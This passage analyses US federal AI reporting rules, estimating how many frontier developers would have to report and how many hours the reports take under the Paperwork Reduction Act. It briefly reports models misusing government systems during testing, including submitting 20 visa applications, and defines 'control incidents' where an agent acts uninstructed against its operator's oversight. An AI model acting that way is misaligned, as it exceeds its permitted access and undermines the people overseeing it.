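A second bill would create more kinds of collection. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026), a new under secretary at Commerce would receive registrations and incident reports, and large developers would have to write and publish a framework. Publishing the framework could also count as a collection, although much of that duty would come directly from Congress. The under secretary could raise the bill's thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending to focus on fewer developers. Doing so would reduce the total burden but would not take the regulations below the ten-person threshold. LegiScan's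 *FRONTIER Act* lists the bill, H.R. 9925, as pending in the Energy and Commerce Committee, with sponsors from both parties.

### The framework for reviewing frontier models

In June 2026, Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directed several agencies to design a voluntary framework for reviewing the most capable models before release. The NSA's director would decide which models had enough cyber capability to be "covered frontier models." Developers could ask the government whether a model qualified, and could give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing.

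The order contains no burden estimate and didn't need one, because it instructs agencies rather than companies. Whether the framework needs approval depends on what the agencies ask developers to provide. If government testers use a model and record what it does, they are observing it directly, which OMB does not count as collecting information. If agencies send every developer the same form about its training runs and security, the form is probably a collection of information. The NSA might be able to use the intelligence exemption for its own part, but the order also gives the Treasury, Commerce and other departments a role in designing the framework.

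Outsiders could not check which of these descriptions fits. In July, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) reported doubts about the review process and whether it was truly voluntary. The government had not released the framework by October 13, when *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) described uncertainty about which models it covered. Outsiders therefore could not see whether the framework contained a burden estimate or control number. Keeping the questions secret is also hard to reconcile with the public notices that ordinary PRA approval involves.

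If the framework did need a control number and lacked one, developers could still take part, because the Act does not forbid answering an unapproved request. It would also protect a developer that refused, even from losing a license. Conner's title calls the framework a "de facto" licensing system, and if that is accurate, a developer denied permission to release a model could challenge the denial. Proving the denial would be difficult, because an agency with no formal power to block a release would probably say that it had only made a request.

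The administration also obtained promises from individual companies. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. A promise to improve internal controls isn't a collection unless the government also asks for reports or records. If it did ask, six companies would be too few on a simple count, but the industry presumption might still apply because the companies are so large.

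### The October demand for incident reports

The administration used much stronger language on October 9, 2026. Anthropic had told the government that its models had misused government and other systems, including by submitting 20 visa applications through a State Department website during testing. In response, a White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force declared that AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models." The task force called the process "not optional" and applied it to all AI companies. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) published the full statement in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*.

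The statement doesn't define an incident or name an office to receive reports. It cites no statute that makes reporting compulsory, although it mentions a memorandum of understanding with the leading developers. Curi and colleagues point out that it also doesn't explain how the government would enforce the demand. It contains no burden estimate or control number. OMB could have approved a collection separately, but an agency must display the control number to the people it expects to answer.

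The PRA probably applies if the demand is meant literally. A request to every AI company either reaches ten persons outright or falls under the industry presumption. The Act's definition of an agency includes the Executive Office of the President, but this leaves some doubt because courts have read similar words in the Freedom of Information Act as excluding the president's closest advisers. The task force could also invoke the intelligence exemption, since one of its leaders is the director of national intelligence. But its other leaders include the heads of the FTC and the federal personnel office, so it would be hard to describe the whole project as an intelligence activity.

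The statement is better read as a political warning, with the actual collection still to come. A few days later, the task force put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing an incident-reporting process (Hoefer 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). A standard process for all developers would be much easier to recognize as a collection than a press statement. Michael's staff would also have a specific process whose burden they could estimate.

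The schedule could make ordinary approval difficult. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported the start of the task force's work on October 16. The first comment period and OIRA's review alone can take 120 days. If the reporting process had to be running within 120 days, the government would probably need to request emergency approval.

NIST (the government's standards institute), NSA and CISA (the civilian cybersecurity agency) also published advice on some of the same topics. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) lists ten voluntary practices, the ninth of which is "Notify Government." It defines a control incident as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's limits or oversight. Hoefer notes that the agencies also ask companies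 to keep tamper-resistant logs, analyze causes and share information about near misses.

General advice to keep good logs is probably not a collection, and many developers would keep them anyway. A request that all developers send the same details to the government is more likely to be one, even if it is voluntary, so the notification practice is the part most likely to need approval. The document describes the practices as voluntary, so a missing control number would have little immediate effect on a company that ignored them.

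Incentives could change that. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* describes a later effort by the task force to persuade agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents. If only companies that reported could receive this leniency, a company that refused to report might argue that losing it was a penalty under the PRA. The argument is untested for AI companies, and its success would depend on whether the leniency was a defined benefit or was left to a prosecutor's or regulator's discretion. Even if nobody could penalize a developer for failing to file a report, it could still be sued for the incident itself, such as its model breaking into a hospital's network.

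According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), companies were still deciding how, when and what to report at the end of November. One developer might report only successful break-ins while another reports every failed attempt. Officials could not produce a useful burden estimate under those conditions, because the number of reports would depend on how each company defined an incident.

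## Counting the companies and the reports

The first two terms of the burden formula are respondents and responses per year. BIS stated neither, but its range of zero to 15 companies is a rough count of respondents. That range was reasonable for September 2024, but several more companies have since passed the threshold for computing clusters. It is hard to tell which companies have passed the threshold for training runs.

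### The basis for zero to 15

The low end of the range fits the public data on training runs. BIS wrote in the Federal Register that the threshold of 10^26 operations "currently exceeds all or virtually all models in use." It cited *Tracking large-scale AI models* (2024) by Rahman, Owen and You of Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI computing. They found 81 models that used more than 10^23 operations, but only a few that used 10^25 or more. Their figures imply that GPT-4, then one of the largest, used about 2 × 10^25, a fifth of the reporting threshold.

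The same article suggested that the number might not stay at zero. If training runs kept growing fourfold each year, the largest would pass 10^26 during 2024. Rahman and colleagues also listed 86 models that might exceed 10^23 but had no confirmed figure, and they named Anthropic's Claude 3 as one whose computing was unknown. In October 2024, Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* still included no model believed to be above 10^26. Epoch AI expected the first in 2024 or 2025.

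BIS gave no basis for the high end. The article it cited covers models, not clusters, and the proposal cites nothing else on the number of companies. BIS may have relied on answers to its January survey, which would be better evidence than public data, but it did not say so. It also counted only companies that already exceeded the thresholds, although companies that planned to exceed them within six months would also have to report.

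Some uncertainty was unavoidable, because one purpose of the rule was to find out how many US companies were developing these models or had the hardware to do so.

### How many chips make a reportable cluster

The cluster threshold is 10^20 operations per second at theoretical maximum speed. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI training chip in 2024, can perform about 9.9 × 10^14 operations per second on 16-bit numbers, not counting any gain from skipping zeros. The number of chips needed is therefore:

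10^20 ÷ (9.9 × 10^14) ≈ 101,000

The H100 is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, which are more precise. If 8-bit operations count, about 51,000 chips are enough to reach the threshold. BIS's draft regulation refers to "integer or floating-point operations" without giving a number of bits. The phrase "for AI training" favors the 16-bit reading because training usually used 16-bit numbers in 2024, but the mention of integers favors the 8-bit reading because the H100's fastest integer operations use 8 bits.

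The choice could have decided which companies had to report. Epoch AI publishes a table of large data centers, with their size in H100-equivalents, a unit that Epoch AI defines as the peak performance of one H100. The version from about June 2026 gives these counts for sites in the United States:

| Date | Sites above about 101,000 (16-bit) | Sites above about 51,000 (8-bit) |
|---|---|---|
| October 11, 2024, when comments closed | None clearly; xAI's Colossus 1 was at about 100,000 | Four: Colossus 1, two of Google's, and one with no listed owner |
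| May 31, 2026 | 20, with eight owners | 29, with the same eight owners and one site with no listed owner |

In 2024, Google would have had to report its clusters under the 8-bit reading, but apparently not under the 16-bit reading. By May 2026, the choice of reading made little difference to the list of companies. The 8-bit reading added nine sites, but eight belonged to companies that already had a larger one.

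The ambiguity may matter more with newer chips. In a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov notes that Nvidia's Rubin chip is about 4.4 times as fast in 8-bit as in 16-bit, rather than the usual two times. A Rubin cluster could therefore be below the threshold if measured by its 16-bit speed and well above it if measured by its 8-bit speed.

The threshold also has a networking condition, which BIS had already tightened. The executive order covered machines connected at over 100 gigabits per second, and the proposal raised this to 300, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2024) pointed out. A cluster connected at 200 gigabits per second would have met this condition under the order but not under the proposal.

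### The count in late 2026

The eight owners in the May 2026 count were Amazon, CoreWeave, Fluidstack, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). The largest sites are now far above the threshold. In late November, Epoch AI estimated SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 at 1,475,000 H100-equivalents and the fifth-largest site, Microsoft's in Atlanta, at 769,000. At its theoretical maximum, Colossus 2 could perform 10^26 16-bit operations in about 19 hours, compared with 11.6 days for a cluster exactly at the threshold.

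These counts could be wrong in either direction. Epoch AI treats nearby buildings with a shared owner or operator as one data center, and warns that they "may or may not be networked together," so a large site could consist of several clusters that are each too small to report. But Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimated in September 2026 that its data covered 44% of the world's AI computing, so it has probably missed some reportable clusters. The counts also change quickly. One October revision in Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* raised Meta's Los Lunas site from 100,000 to 134,000 H100-equivalents, past the 16-bit threshold.

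There is much less evidence on training runs. According to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), the first model above 10^26 was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, five months after BIS published its proposal. Epoch AI projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027, with low and high scenarios of 10 and 80. The projection of 30 assumes that the largest training runs keep growing by a factor of 4.6 each year. Epoch AI lists Grok 4's training run as the largest known, at about 5 × 10^26.

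Anthropic has since given a reason to think the projection is too high. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 operations. He attributes this to better algorithms, which now let developers get more from each operation, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Kaplan also thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 operations in a single run, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

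These companies can still use a lot of computing power even if their training runs are smaller. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes how the leading companies spend heavily on experiments to find the best way to train a model. If each experiment is a separate run, a company could use far more than 10^26 operations in a year without conducting a reportable run.

Kaplan's statement makes the lower scenarios more plausible, but it covers only one company, so it does not refute the projection. Anthropic could still have to report, because Kaplan said only "most" and a single run above the threshold is enough. Nesov guesses that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, exceeded it. Anthropic has also postponed the initial training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, and Nesov guesses that this run will use about 1.5 × 10^27. If that is roughly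 right, Anthropic would have to notify BIS of the plan even if every model it had already released was below the threshold.

### Why the two triggers catch different companies

The companies with reportable clusters now only partly overlap with the companies that carry out reportable training runs, mainly because many AI developers rent their computing power. In 2024 it was reasonable to expect a company with such a cluster to use it for such a run. In Epoch AI's table, Amazon owns the New Carlisle site that Anthropic uses, and Oracle owns the Abilene site that OpenAI uses. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI owns any of the US sites listed. CoreWeave and Fluidstack own large clusters but mainly rent them out. Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that the leading AI developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power.

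The draft regulation does not define "coming into possession," so it is unclear whether a tenant must report a cluster it rents. If renting counts, Amazon and Anthropic might both have to report the New Carlisle cluster. If it doesn't, a developer that rents its computers and keeps every training run below 10^26 operations would have nothing to report, even if it had one of the most capable models in the world.

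It is unclear whether owners must keep reporting on a large cluster once it is built. BIS's explanation of the rule covers anyone who acquires, develops or "possesses" one, but the draft regulation covers "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession of" one. The draft wording describes an event, so an owner that finished building a cluster and simply kept it running might have no applicable activity after the first report. This may matter little while the largest owners keep expanding their sites, but it would shrink the count if construction slowed.

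Adding OpenAI and Anthropic to the eight cluster owners gives ten companies, still within BIS's range. The true number could be somewhat higher because the data has gaps. The ten companies would have very different amounts to report. BIS's questions had to address model weights and red-team tests, and a company that only rents out computers could answer many of them in a line or two, while a developer with several frontier models would need to give longer answers.

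### How many filings a year

The number of responses depends on how often BIS sends questions and how often it finds the answers wanting. The proposal's quarterly schedule implies these totals for one company over a year:

| Situation | Notices or affirmations | Sets of answers | Corrections and clarifications | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active, but answers in full once and then reports no changes | 4 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
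| Active, and answers questions every quarter | 4 | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| The same, with one correction and one clarification per set of answers | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| No longer active | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The count could exceed 16, because BIS could keep sending back an incomplete answer or ask for corrections to the notices. A company that has stopped its reportable activities would file four affirmations in its first year and three in its second, then nothing unless it resumed them.

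For 15 active companies, the first three rows give 75, 120 and 240 filings a year. BIS could also have counted everything a company sends in a quarter as one response, which would give 60 a year. Either method is acceptable if the hours per response match it. Multiplying 60 responses by the hours needed for one short email would seriously underestimate the burden, while multiplying 240 by the hours needed for a full set of answers would seriously overestimate it.

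### Why the count would not hold for three years

A single training run could require filings for most of a three-year approval period. Suppose the rule had taken effect in early 2025, and a company planned one run from September to December of that year. The company would report the run as planned in its April and July notices, as in progress in its October notice, and as the previous quarter's activity in its January 2026 notice. It would then file seven affirmations, the last in October 2027. In total, it would send 11 emails over 30 months, not counting any answers to BIS's questions.

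Including planned runs also makes it harder to predict who will report. A company that announced a run and then canceled it would still have been a respondent, and one that kept postponing a run could report the same plan for several quarters. Developers would have to decide how firm an intention must be to count as a plan, with little guidance from the draft regulation.

BIS defined training broadly enough to include fine-tuning, but did not explain whether the stages of training add up to one run. Suppose a developer spends 7 × 10^25 operations on a model's initial training and 5 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards good answers. The total exceeds the 10^26 threshold, although neither stage does on its own. Anthropic's figures include the later stages, according to backslashN, so most of its 2026 models would fall below the threshold either way. But if the stages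 add up, even a small update to a model already above 10^26 might be a new applicable activity, which would restart the count of seven affirmations. Epoch AI avoids this problem in its projections by counting a model and its later variants once.

The thresholds could also change. BIS thought that updating them might limit the number of additional companies. Without an update, the cluster threshold would soon become easy to exceed. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of the leading systems doubled every nine months, or 16-fold over a three-year approval. Epoch AI's newer table shows the record for a single data center doubling every seven months, or about 35-fold over three years.

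Raising the training threshold to 10^27 would exclude every run whose size is publicly known. But since June 2026 Anthropic has called for a threshold of 10^25 for large developers, a tenth of the figure in BIS's proposal and in the California and New York laws on frontier AI. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* had identified more than 30 models above 10^25 by June 2025, and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. Both counts are worldwide, and one US company may account for several models, so the number of respondents would grow more slowly than the number of models.

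## Estimating the hours each report takes

The last factor in the burden formula, hours per response, is the hardest for an outsider to check. Outsiders can roughly count the companies from public data on chips and data centers, but they can't tell from it how long engineers and lawyers would need to answer a question. The companies may not know either, since few people record how long each form takes.

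### Where agencies get their figures

*Estimate burden*, a page of OIRA's guide for federal staff, tells agencies to consult a representative sample of likely respondents, but not to run a special survey to do so unless directed to. This leaves agencies much freedom in how they estimate hours, and most combine several methods.

The easiest method is to reuse the figure from a similar past collection. This works well if the questions have barely changed and the agency has some record of how long people took. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does this for its industrial surveys. When it renewed its generic clearance in 2025, it kept the 2022 estimate of 11 hours and cited the same eight past surveys as support. The main change to the explanation was the length of experience BIS cited, which went from "more than 25 years" to "more than 35 years."

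The one close precedent for AI reports was the mandatory survey of January 2024. The 2025 renewal lists a "Frontier Artificial Intelligence Assessment" among recent surveys, presumably the same one, but gives no hours for it. Hours from even a few responses would have been better evidence than decades of surveys about circuit boards and rocket engines.

Staff judgment is the next cheapest method. An official reads the draft questions and estimates how long each answer should take. This works for questions about a company's address or number of employees, but other questions require the official to know how respondents work. An official who understands AI may know what a good description of a security program looks like but not how many people at the company must approve it. These estimates are probably too low, because the time spent drafting is easier to imagine than the time spent getting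 approvals.

Agencies can also test a draft on fewer than ten outsiders, which normally needs no OMB approval. For its 2020 survey of Air Force suppliers, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) consulted nine people from four organizations, including Raytheon and Teledyne. Twelve people from companies and industry groups helped with a later survey on microelectronics. That would be allowed without approval if BIS discussed the draft with them rather than asking each the same questions.

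Small trials suit this industry unusually well because four AI developers could be a quarter or more of everyone who would have to report, whereas four organizations are a small sample of 10,000 Air Force suppliers. But a trial that reached nearly every developer might fall under OMB's presumption about questions to a substantial majority of an industry. A realistic trial would also be a lot of work for the company, which can't find out how long a full account of its security takes to write without writing most of one. A quick read-through would mainly test whether the questions make sense.

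Surveying respondents after they report gives the most direct evidence. A survey of ten or more respondents needs its own OMB approval, although an agency can avoid a separate approval by adding a question about hours to the end of the main questionnaire. The answers are estimates from memory, and a company that dislikes the rule has a reason to estimate high. For a new report, the answers come too late for the first approval, but they would be very useful for the renewal three years later.

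The last method is a task list. The agency breaks the response into steps, decides who does each one, and assigns minutes or hours to each job type. OIRA's guide sorts the workers into four groups:

- clerical and other unskilled workers
- skilled and technical workers
- professionals and managers
- executives

A task list can look more precise than it is, since each entry may be a guess and any step the agency forgets counts as zero hours. But it lets companies dispute specific entries, for example by replying that legal review takes 40 hours rather than four. If the agency gives only a total, a company can do little except call it too low.

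All of these methods work less well when the questions are further from what a company already tracks. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a framework from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation that would have developers disclose how they use AI to build new models. A developer that already measures this could answer in an afternoon, but one that doesn't might first have to decide what counts as AI doing the work and then build a way to measure it. An agency that consulted both companies could get estimates that differ a hundredfold.

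### What 5,000 hours means for one company

Since BIS published only a total, the hours per company depend on how many companies share it. For 15 companies reporting quarterly:

5,000 hours ÷ 15 companies ≈ 333 hours per company per year

333 hours ÷ 4 quarters ≈ 83 hours per company per quarter

CCIA (2024), a trade association for technology companies, also took the estimate to cover 15 companies in its comment on the proposal. But 15 was the top of BIS's range, and a smaller number makes the burden on each company heavier:

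| Companies | Hours each per year | Hours each per quarter | Yearly hours compared with one 11-hour survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 333 | 83 | 30 times |
| 10 | 500 | 125 | 45 times |
| 6 | 833 | 208 | 76 times |
| 5 | 1,000 | 250 | 91 times |

Judging by public data, about ten companies would have to report in late 2026. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, names six US companies as developing frontier models: OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which it considers clearly ahead, plus Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft.

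BIS may not have based its 5,000-hour total on 15 companies, since 5,000 doesn't divide evenly by 15. Ten companies at 500 hours each, or five at 1,000, would give exactly 5,000. BIS could also have multiplied by 15 and rounded, or picked 5,000 as a plausible round total without multiplying.

For a large company, 333 hours is a small amount of work, equal to about two months of one person's full-time work, or two weeks each quarter. The 30-day deadline would make it somewhat harder because the work would fall on several busy people at once. If six people shared the 83 hours for one quarter, each would spend about 14 hours on the answers within the month.

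The average could also be far from every company's actual hours. Executive Order 14110, as BIS summarizes it in the Federal Register (2024), requires the owner of a large cluster to report that the cluster exists, where it is and how much computing power it has. A company that only rents out computers might do that in a few days a year. Suppose ten such companies spend 50 hours each and five developers spend 900 hours each. The total is again 5,000 hours and the average 333, but no company spends close to 333 hours.

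### How ordinary BIS surveys compare

BIS has published estimates for several individual surveys under the same generic clearance:

| Collection | Expected respondents | Hours per response |
|---|---|---|
| Software suppliers, 2019 | 1,000 | 14 |
| Air Force suppliers, 2020 | 10,000 | 14 |
| Microelectronics companies | 1,000 | 16 |
| The generic clearance as a whole | 28,000 a year | 11, with a range of 8 to 14 |
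| Proposed AI reports, 2024 | Up to 15 | 83 a quarter, if 15 companies share the total |

None of the three individual surveys has an estimate near the clearance's average of 11 hours. The surveys of software suppliers and Air Force suppliers are both estimated at 14 hours, the top of the clearance's range, although the first covered software and security products and the second covered maintenance, parts and supply chains for military aircraft. The third survey's estimate is above the range. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) based the software estimate on "overall past experience" and feedback from companies that had answered other surveys, and it gave much the same explanation for the other two. BIS seems to have used 14 hours as a standard figure and adjusted it when a survey seemed unusually long.

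The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave inconsistent estimates even within its microelectronics survey. In its supporting statement, BIS told OMB that a response would take 16 hours, but it printed 14 hours on the questionnaire, perhaps because it copied the notice from an earlier form. In its online *Frequently Asked Questions*, it told companies to expect 12 to 16 hours. Over 1,000 companies, even the two-hour difference between 14 and 16 adds up to 2,000 hours, or 40% of the whole estimate for AI.

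BIS expected companies to complete a detailed microelectronics questionnaire in those hours, including sections on facilities, products, suppliers, employment, finances, research and joint ventures. One table has 14 columns and room for 50 facilities, so a large manufacturer could have to make about 700 entries in it, while a small design firm would fill in one row. Sixteen hours might be a reasonable average for the two but far too low for the manufacturer. BIS acknowledged in its statement that the time would vary with company size, but it didn't estimate by how much.

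Some BIS collections take far less time. A notice for another mandatory BIS program, which helps companies find government expertise and surplus equipment, estimates one hour for each of 2,400 responses.

Several features of the ordinary surveys keep the hours down, and the AI proposal has few of them. Most survey answers are numbers or drop-down choices. BIS expected a few questions in the software survey to need discussion among several people, but it wanted only brief written answers. In the chip surveys, it accepted estimates in many sections and told companies not to contact suppliers for data they didn't have. The draft AI rule doesn't mention estimates or menus, and its topics call for explanation.

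Menus wouldn't necessarily have been better. SIIA (2024), a trade association for software and information companies, asked BIS to allow more open-ended answers to some questions so companies could explain themselves. When an unusual training method fits none of the options, choosing one can take longer than describing the method, especially if the choice leads to follow-up questions. But it is hard to ask for both more room to explain and fewer hours.

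The AI questions would have been broader and less standardized than BIS's usual ones, so the 83-hour estimate isn't suspiciously high just because it is more than seven times the usual one. Whether 83 hours is enough depends on the tasks each report requires.

### An illustrative task list

The table below applies the task-list method to an imaginary developer that has released one frontier model, is training another, and rents its computing cluster. The hours are invented to show how such an estimate works.

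| Task | Who does it | Set-up, once (low to high) | Each full set of answers (low to high) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute accounting | Training engineers | 30–150 | 8–40 |
| Security description | Security engineers | 20–80 | 20–120 |
| Red-team results | Safety researchers | 10–40 | 15–100 |
| Legal review and coordination | Lawyers and a compliance manager | 20–80 | 15–80 |
| Executive sign-off | Senior executives | 0–10 | 2–10 |
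| Follow-up questions and corrections | All of these | 0 | 10–60 |
| **Total hours** | | **80–360** | **70–410** |

**Compute accounting** means calculating how many operations each training run used and how many the planned runs will use. The low figure applies if the company already logs this automatically. The high figure applies if engineers must reconstruct it from several systems and decide whether fine-tuning counts toward the same run. SIIA pointed out that developers use different methods to calculate compute. It recommended that BIS adopt principles already agreed by the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers. Longer instructions might reduce the burden here, because with a standard method engineers wouldn't have to choose one and lawyers wouldn't have to defend the choice.

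The security description has the widest range of possible hours, because the proposal covers physical and cybersecurity protections for both the training process and the model weights. BIS also said it wanted to know about developers' cybersecurity "resources and practices." Depending on how BIS asks the question, a developer might need to write only a ten-page overview or give separate answers for each data center, with help from the cloud company that runs the buildings.

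**Red-team results** could take little time to report if BIS accepted existing test reports. BIS named four subjects: help with biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, the use of tools to influence real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy itself. A developer that had tested several versions of a model on all four would need to select results, explain the methods and describe what it did about any problems. The hours in the table exclude the tests themselves. The draft rule would require companies to report test results but not to run new tests. If BIS's questions led a developer to run extra tests, they could easily take more hours than everything else in the table.

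**Legal review** takes longer when mistakes can have serious consequences. On the microelectronics form, BIS warned that failure to respond could bring a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both, under the same statute it planned to use for AI. Lawyers would also check that the answers didn't contradict what the company had told investors, customers or other regulators. In the chip surveys, BIS found that one person with a management or legal role often coordinated the response and passed parts to colleagues. The table includes that person's time under legal review.

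**Executive sign-off** takes the fewest hours. The microelectronics form ends with a certification, and BIS could have required one for AI too, since the draft rule let it prescribe the form of the answers. A senior executive might spend only two hours reading the final version, but staff preparing a briefing would spend longer.

**Follow-up** is easy to leave out of an estimate because it happens after the company submits its answers. On its page about the chip surveys, BIS told companies that it was "normal" to receive feedback and required changes after a first submission, along with a later deadline. Corrections were normal even for a spreadsheet with menus, so an estimate for open-ended questions about AI security should include at least one round of them. The FAQ also encouraged companies to send incomplete drafts for early guidance, whereas an incomplete answer under the draft AI rule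 would trigger a 14-day deadline.

### One-time and recurring hours

The first report nearly always takes longest. The company has to interpret the rule, find out who holds each piece of information, decide how to count compute, and set up a secure way to send the answers. Much of this work won't recur, so an agency would overestimate the burden if it used first-year hours for every year. It would miss the set-up hours if it asked an experienced respondent about a routine quarter. Agencies commonly spread the set-up hours over three years, the usual length of an OMB approval.

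The yearly total also depends on how often a company would have to answer in full rather than send a short update, which BIS left unclear. Suppose a short update takes 10 to 40 hours:

| Schedule | Recurring hours per year | First year, with set-up | Average over three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One full set of answers and three short updates | 100–530 | 180–890 | 127–650 |
| Four full sets of answers | 280–1,640 | 360–2,000 | 307–1,760 |

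The second row multiplies one full set by four, which probably overstates the hours, particularly at the high end, because a company could reuse much of its security description from the previous quarter. Even so, the choice of schedule changes the estimate about as much as many of the disputes over individual tasks do.

On these assumptions, 333 hours is plausible for a developer that files one full set and three updates. It is near the bottom of the range for four full sets and a little below the range for the first year. The 1,000 hours implied by five companies would be high for one full set and three updates, and near the middle of the range for four full sets. A leading developer probably has few quarters in which nothing changes, since it is usually training, testing or releasing something. Its real burden would probably fall between those two schedules, so 333 hours looks low for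 it, but not absurdly low. For a company that only owns a cluster, 333 hours looks high.

BIS could have narrowed the range by publishing draft questions. Security and red-team results account for 220 of the 410 hours at the high end, and the hours for both depend heavily on whether BIS wanted existing documents or new essays. Asking more developers for estimates wouldn't have helped as much, because each would have had to guess the questions.

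### Work a developer would do anyway

Some of the work behind a report would happen without a federal rule. The Code of Federal Regulations (2023) allows an agency to leave that work out of its estimate only if it demonstrates that the reporting, recordkeeping or disclosure needed to comply is usual and customary.

That wording matters for AI. Leading developers test their models for dangerous capabilities before releasing them, and many publish the results in a system card, a document that describes a model's abilities, risks and safeguards. Some system cards are well over 100 pages long. An agency could reasonably exclude the time spent on testing and on writing the card from its estimate. But the fact that a company customarily runs a test doesn't show that it customarily explains the results to BIS, so the time it spends adapting the results for the agency would still count.

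The agency also has to decide whether to judge what is customary for each company separately or for the industry as a whole, since OMB's regulation doesn't settle this. If six of 15 companies publish detailed system cards, disclosure is customary for only those six. Separate estimates would be more accurate, and for 15 companies they would take little effort. Oddly, they would also make the rule appear most burdensome for the developers that had previously disclosed the least.

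Customary practices can also change. A developer might publish less in a more competitive year, or stop testing for a risk it no longer considers serious. If a federal rule then required it to continue, the work would become a burden that the original estimate left out. Developers are in a slightly awkward position, because advertising their thorough voluntary testing gives the agency evidence for a lower estimate.

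### Work required by a state or by the EU

Under a separate provision, OMB presumes that a federal collection imposes a federal burden even if a state, local or tribal government also conducts it. The agency can subtract the overlapping work only to the extent that it shows that government would require it without the federal rule.

This would have made little difference to the estimate in September 2024, when no state had a comparable law in force, but it would matter much more now. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, including how they protect unreleased model weights, and a transparency report with each new frontier model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state and, every three months or on another reasonable schedule, send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risks from using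 their own models internally. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, contains similar duties and a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents.

An agency could fairly easily show that California's requirements don't depend on a federal rule, since California adopted them without one. It would be harder to show that the two governments want the same information. A summary of risks from internal use overlaps with BIS's questions about red-team results but doesn't cover training runs planned for the next six months. The state framework describes security in a form suitable for publication, and developers may redact it to protect trade secrets or security, but BIS would presumably want the redacted parts.

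The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is closer in content. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to give the EU's AI Office a report on each of their most capable models, with the results of risk evaluations and a description of the safeguards. These reports go to officials rather than the public, so they can contain more sensitive detail than a system card. But OMB's provision on overlapping requirements mentions only state, local and tribal governments. To exclude work done for the EU from its estimate, an agency would have to argue that reporting to the EU has become part of a developer's normal business. That argument seems reasonable for a company that has signed the code and sells in Europe, but weak for one that hasn't.

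There is a good case that these documents would save a developer a lot of time. The same staff would already have chosen the important test results, agreed on what they mean and written them up clearly. A company that reports to California every quarter also has a coordinator and a reporting schedule. It might use its own models to draft a federal answer from the existing documents, so that people would mainly check the result.

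The checking is also the best argument for a higher estimate. A confidential answer to a federal agency could include unreleased models, security weaknesses and future plans that a company has never described to an outsider. Lawyers would have to compare it with the California summary, the EU report and the system card, because a discrepancy could look like a false statement to at least one government. Each additional regime therefore reduces the drafting but adds to the cross-checking. Different formats add more work, and OIRA's guide gives requests for information in an unfamiliar format as an example of excessive burden.

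The task list allows a rough estimate of how much time existing documents could save. If they halved the hours for compute accounting, security and red-team results but saved nothing on review, sign-off or follow-up, a full set of answers would take about 49 to 280 hours instead of 70 to 410, a reduction of almost a third. If existing documents supplied all the content, 27 to 150 hours would remain. An agency that subtracted everything a developer had already written, and assumed the rest was just attaching files, would leave out more than a third of the work.

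Voluntary reporting to the federal government is harder to subtract from the burden estimate. By August 2026, according to an administration official, the government had completed its voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models. Protect Democracy's *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) asked BIS for the framework's full text. If developers already answer similar questions under that framework, a mandatory rule would add less new work. But an agency would have difficulty showing the public this overlap by citing a document the public hasn't seen. It is also doubtful that work a company does because one federal office asked for it counts as part of the normal course of business.

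If a federal reporting standard overrode SB 53 and required much the same reports, the agency and developers could disagree about how many hours to count as federal burden. The agency might argue that the burden was close to zero because California would have required the work without the federal rule. A developer could answer that the provision applies only when a state "also" conducts the collection, and California no longer would. On the developer's reading, the estimate would include thousands of new federal hours even if the company's employees worked no longer than before.

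## Turning hours into dollars

BIS gave no dollar figure for its AI reports, but its standard method for valuing company time in other surveys would put the cost of 5,000 hours at about $256,000 a year. At a wage closer to what leading AI developers pay, the same hours would cost roughly six times as much.

### From an hourly wage to a loaded wage

An agency first divides the hours among types of worker. For each type it multiplies the hours by an hourly wage, and then by a factor for benefits and overhead:

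labor cost = hours × hourly wage × loading factor

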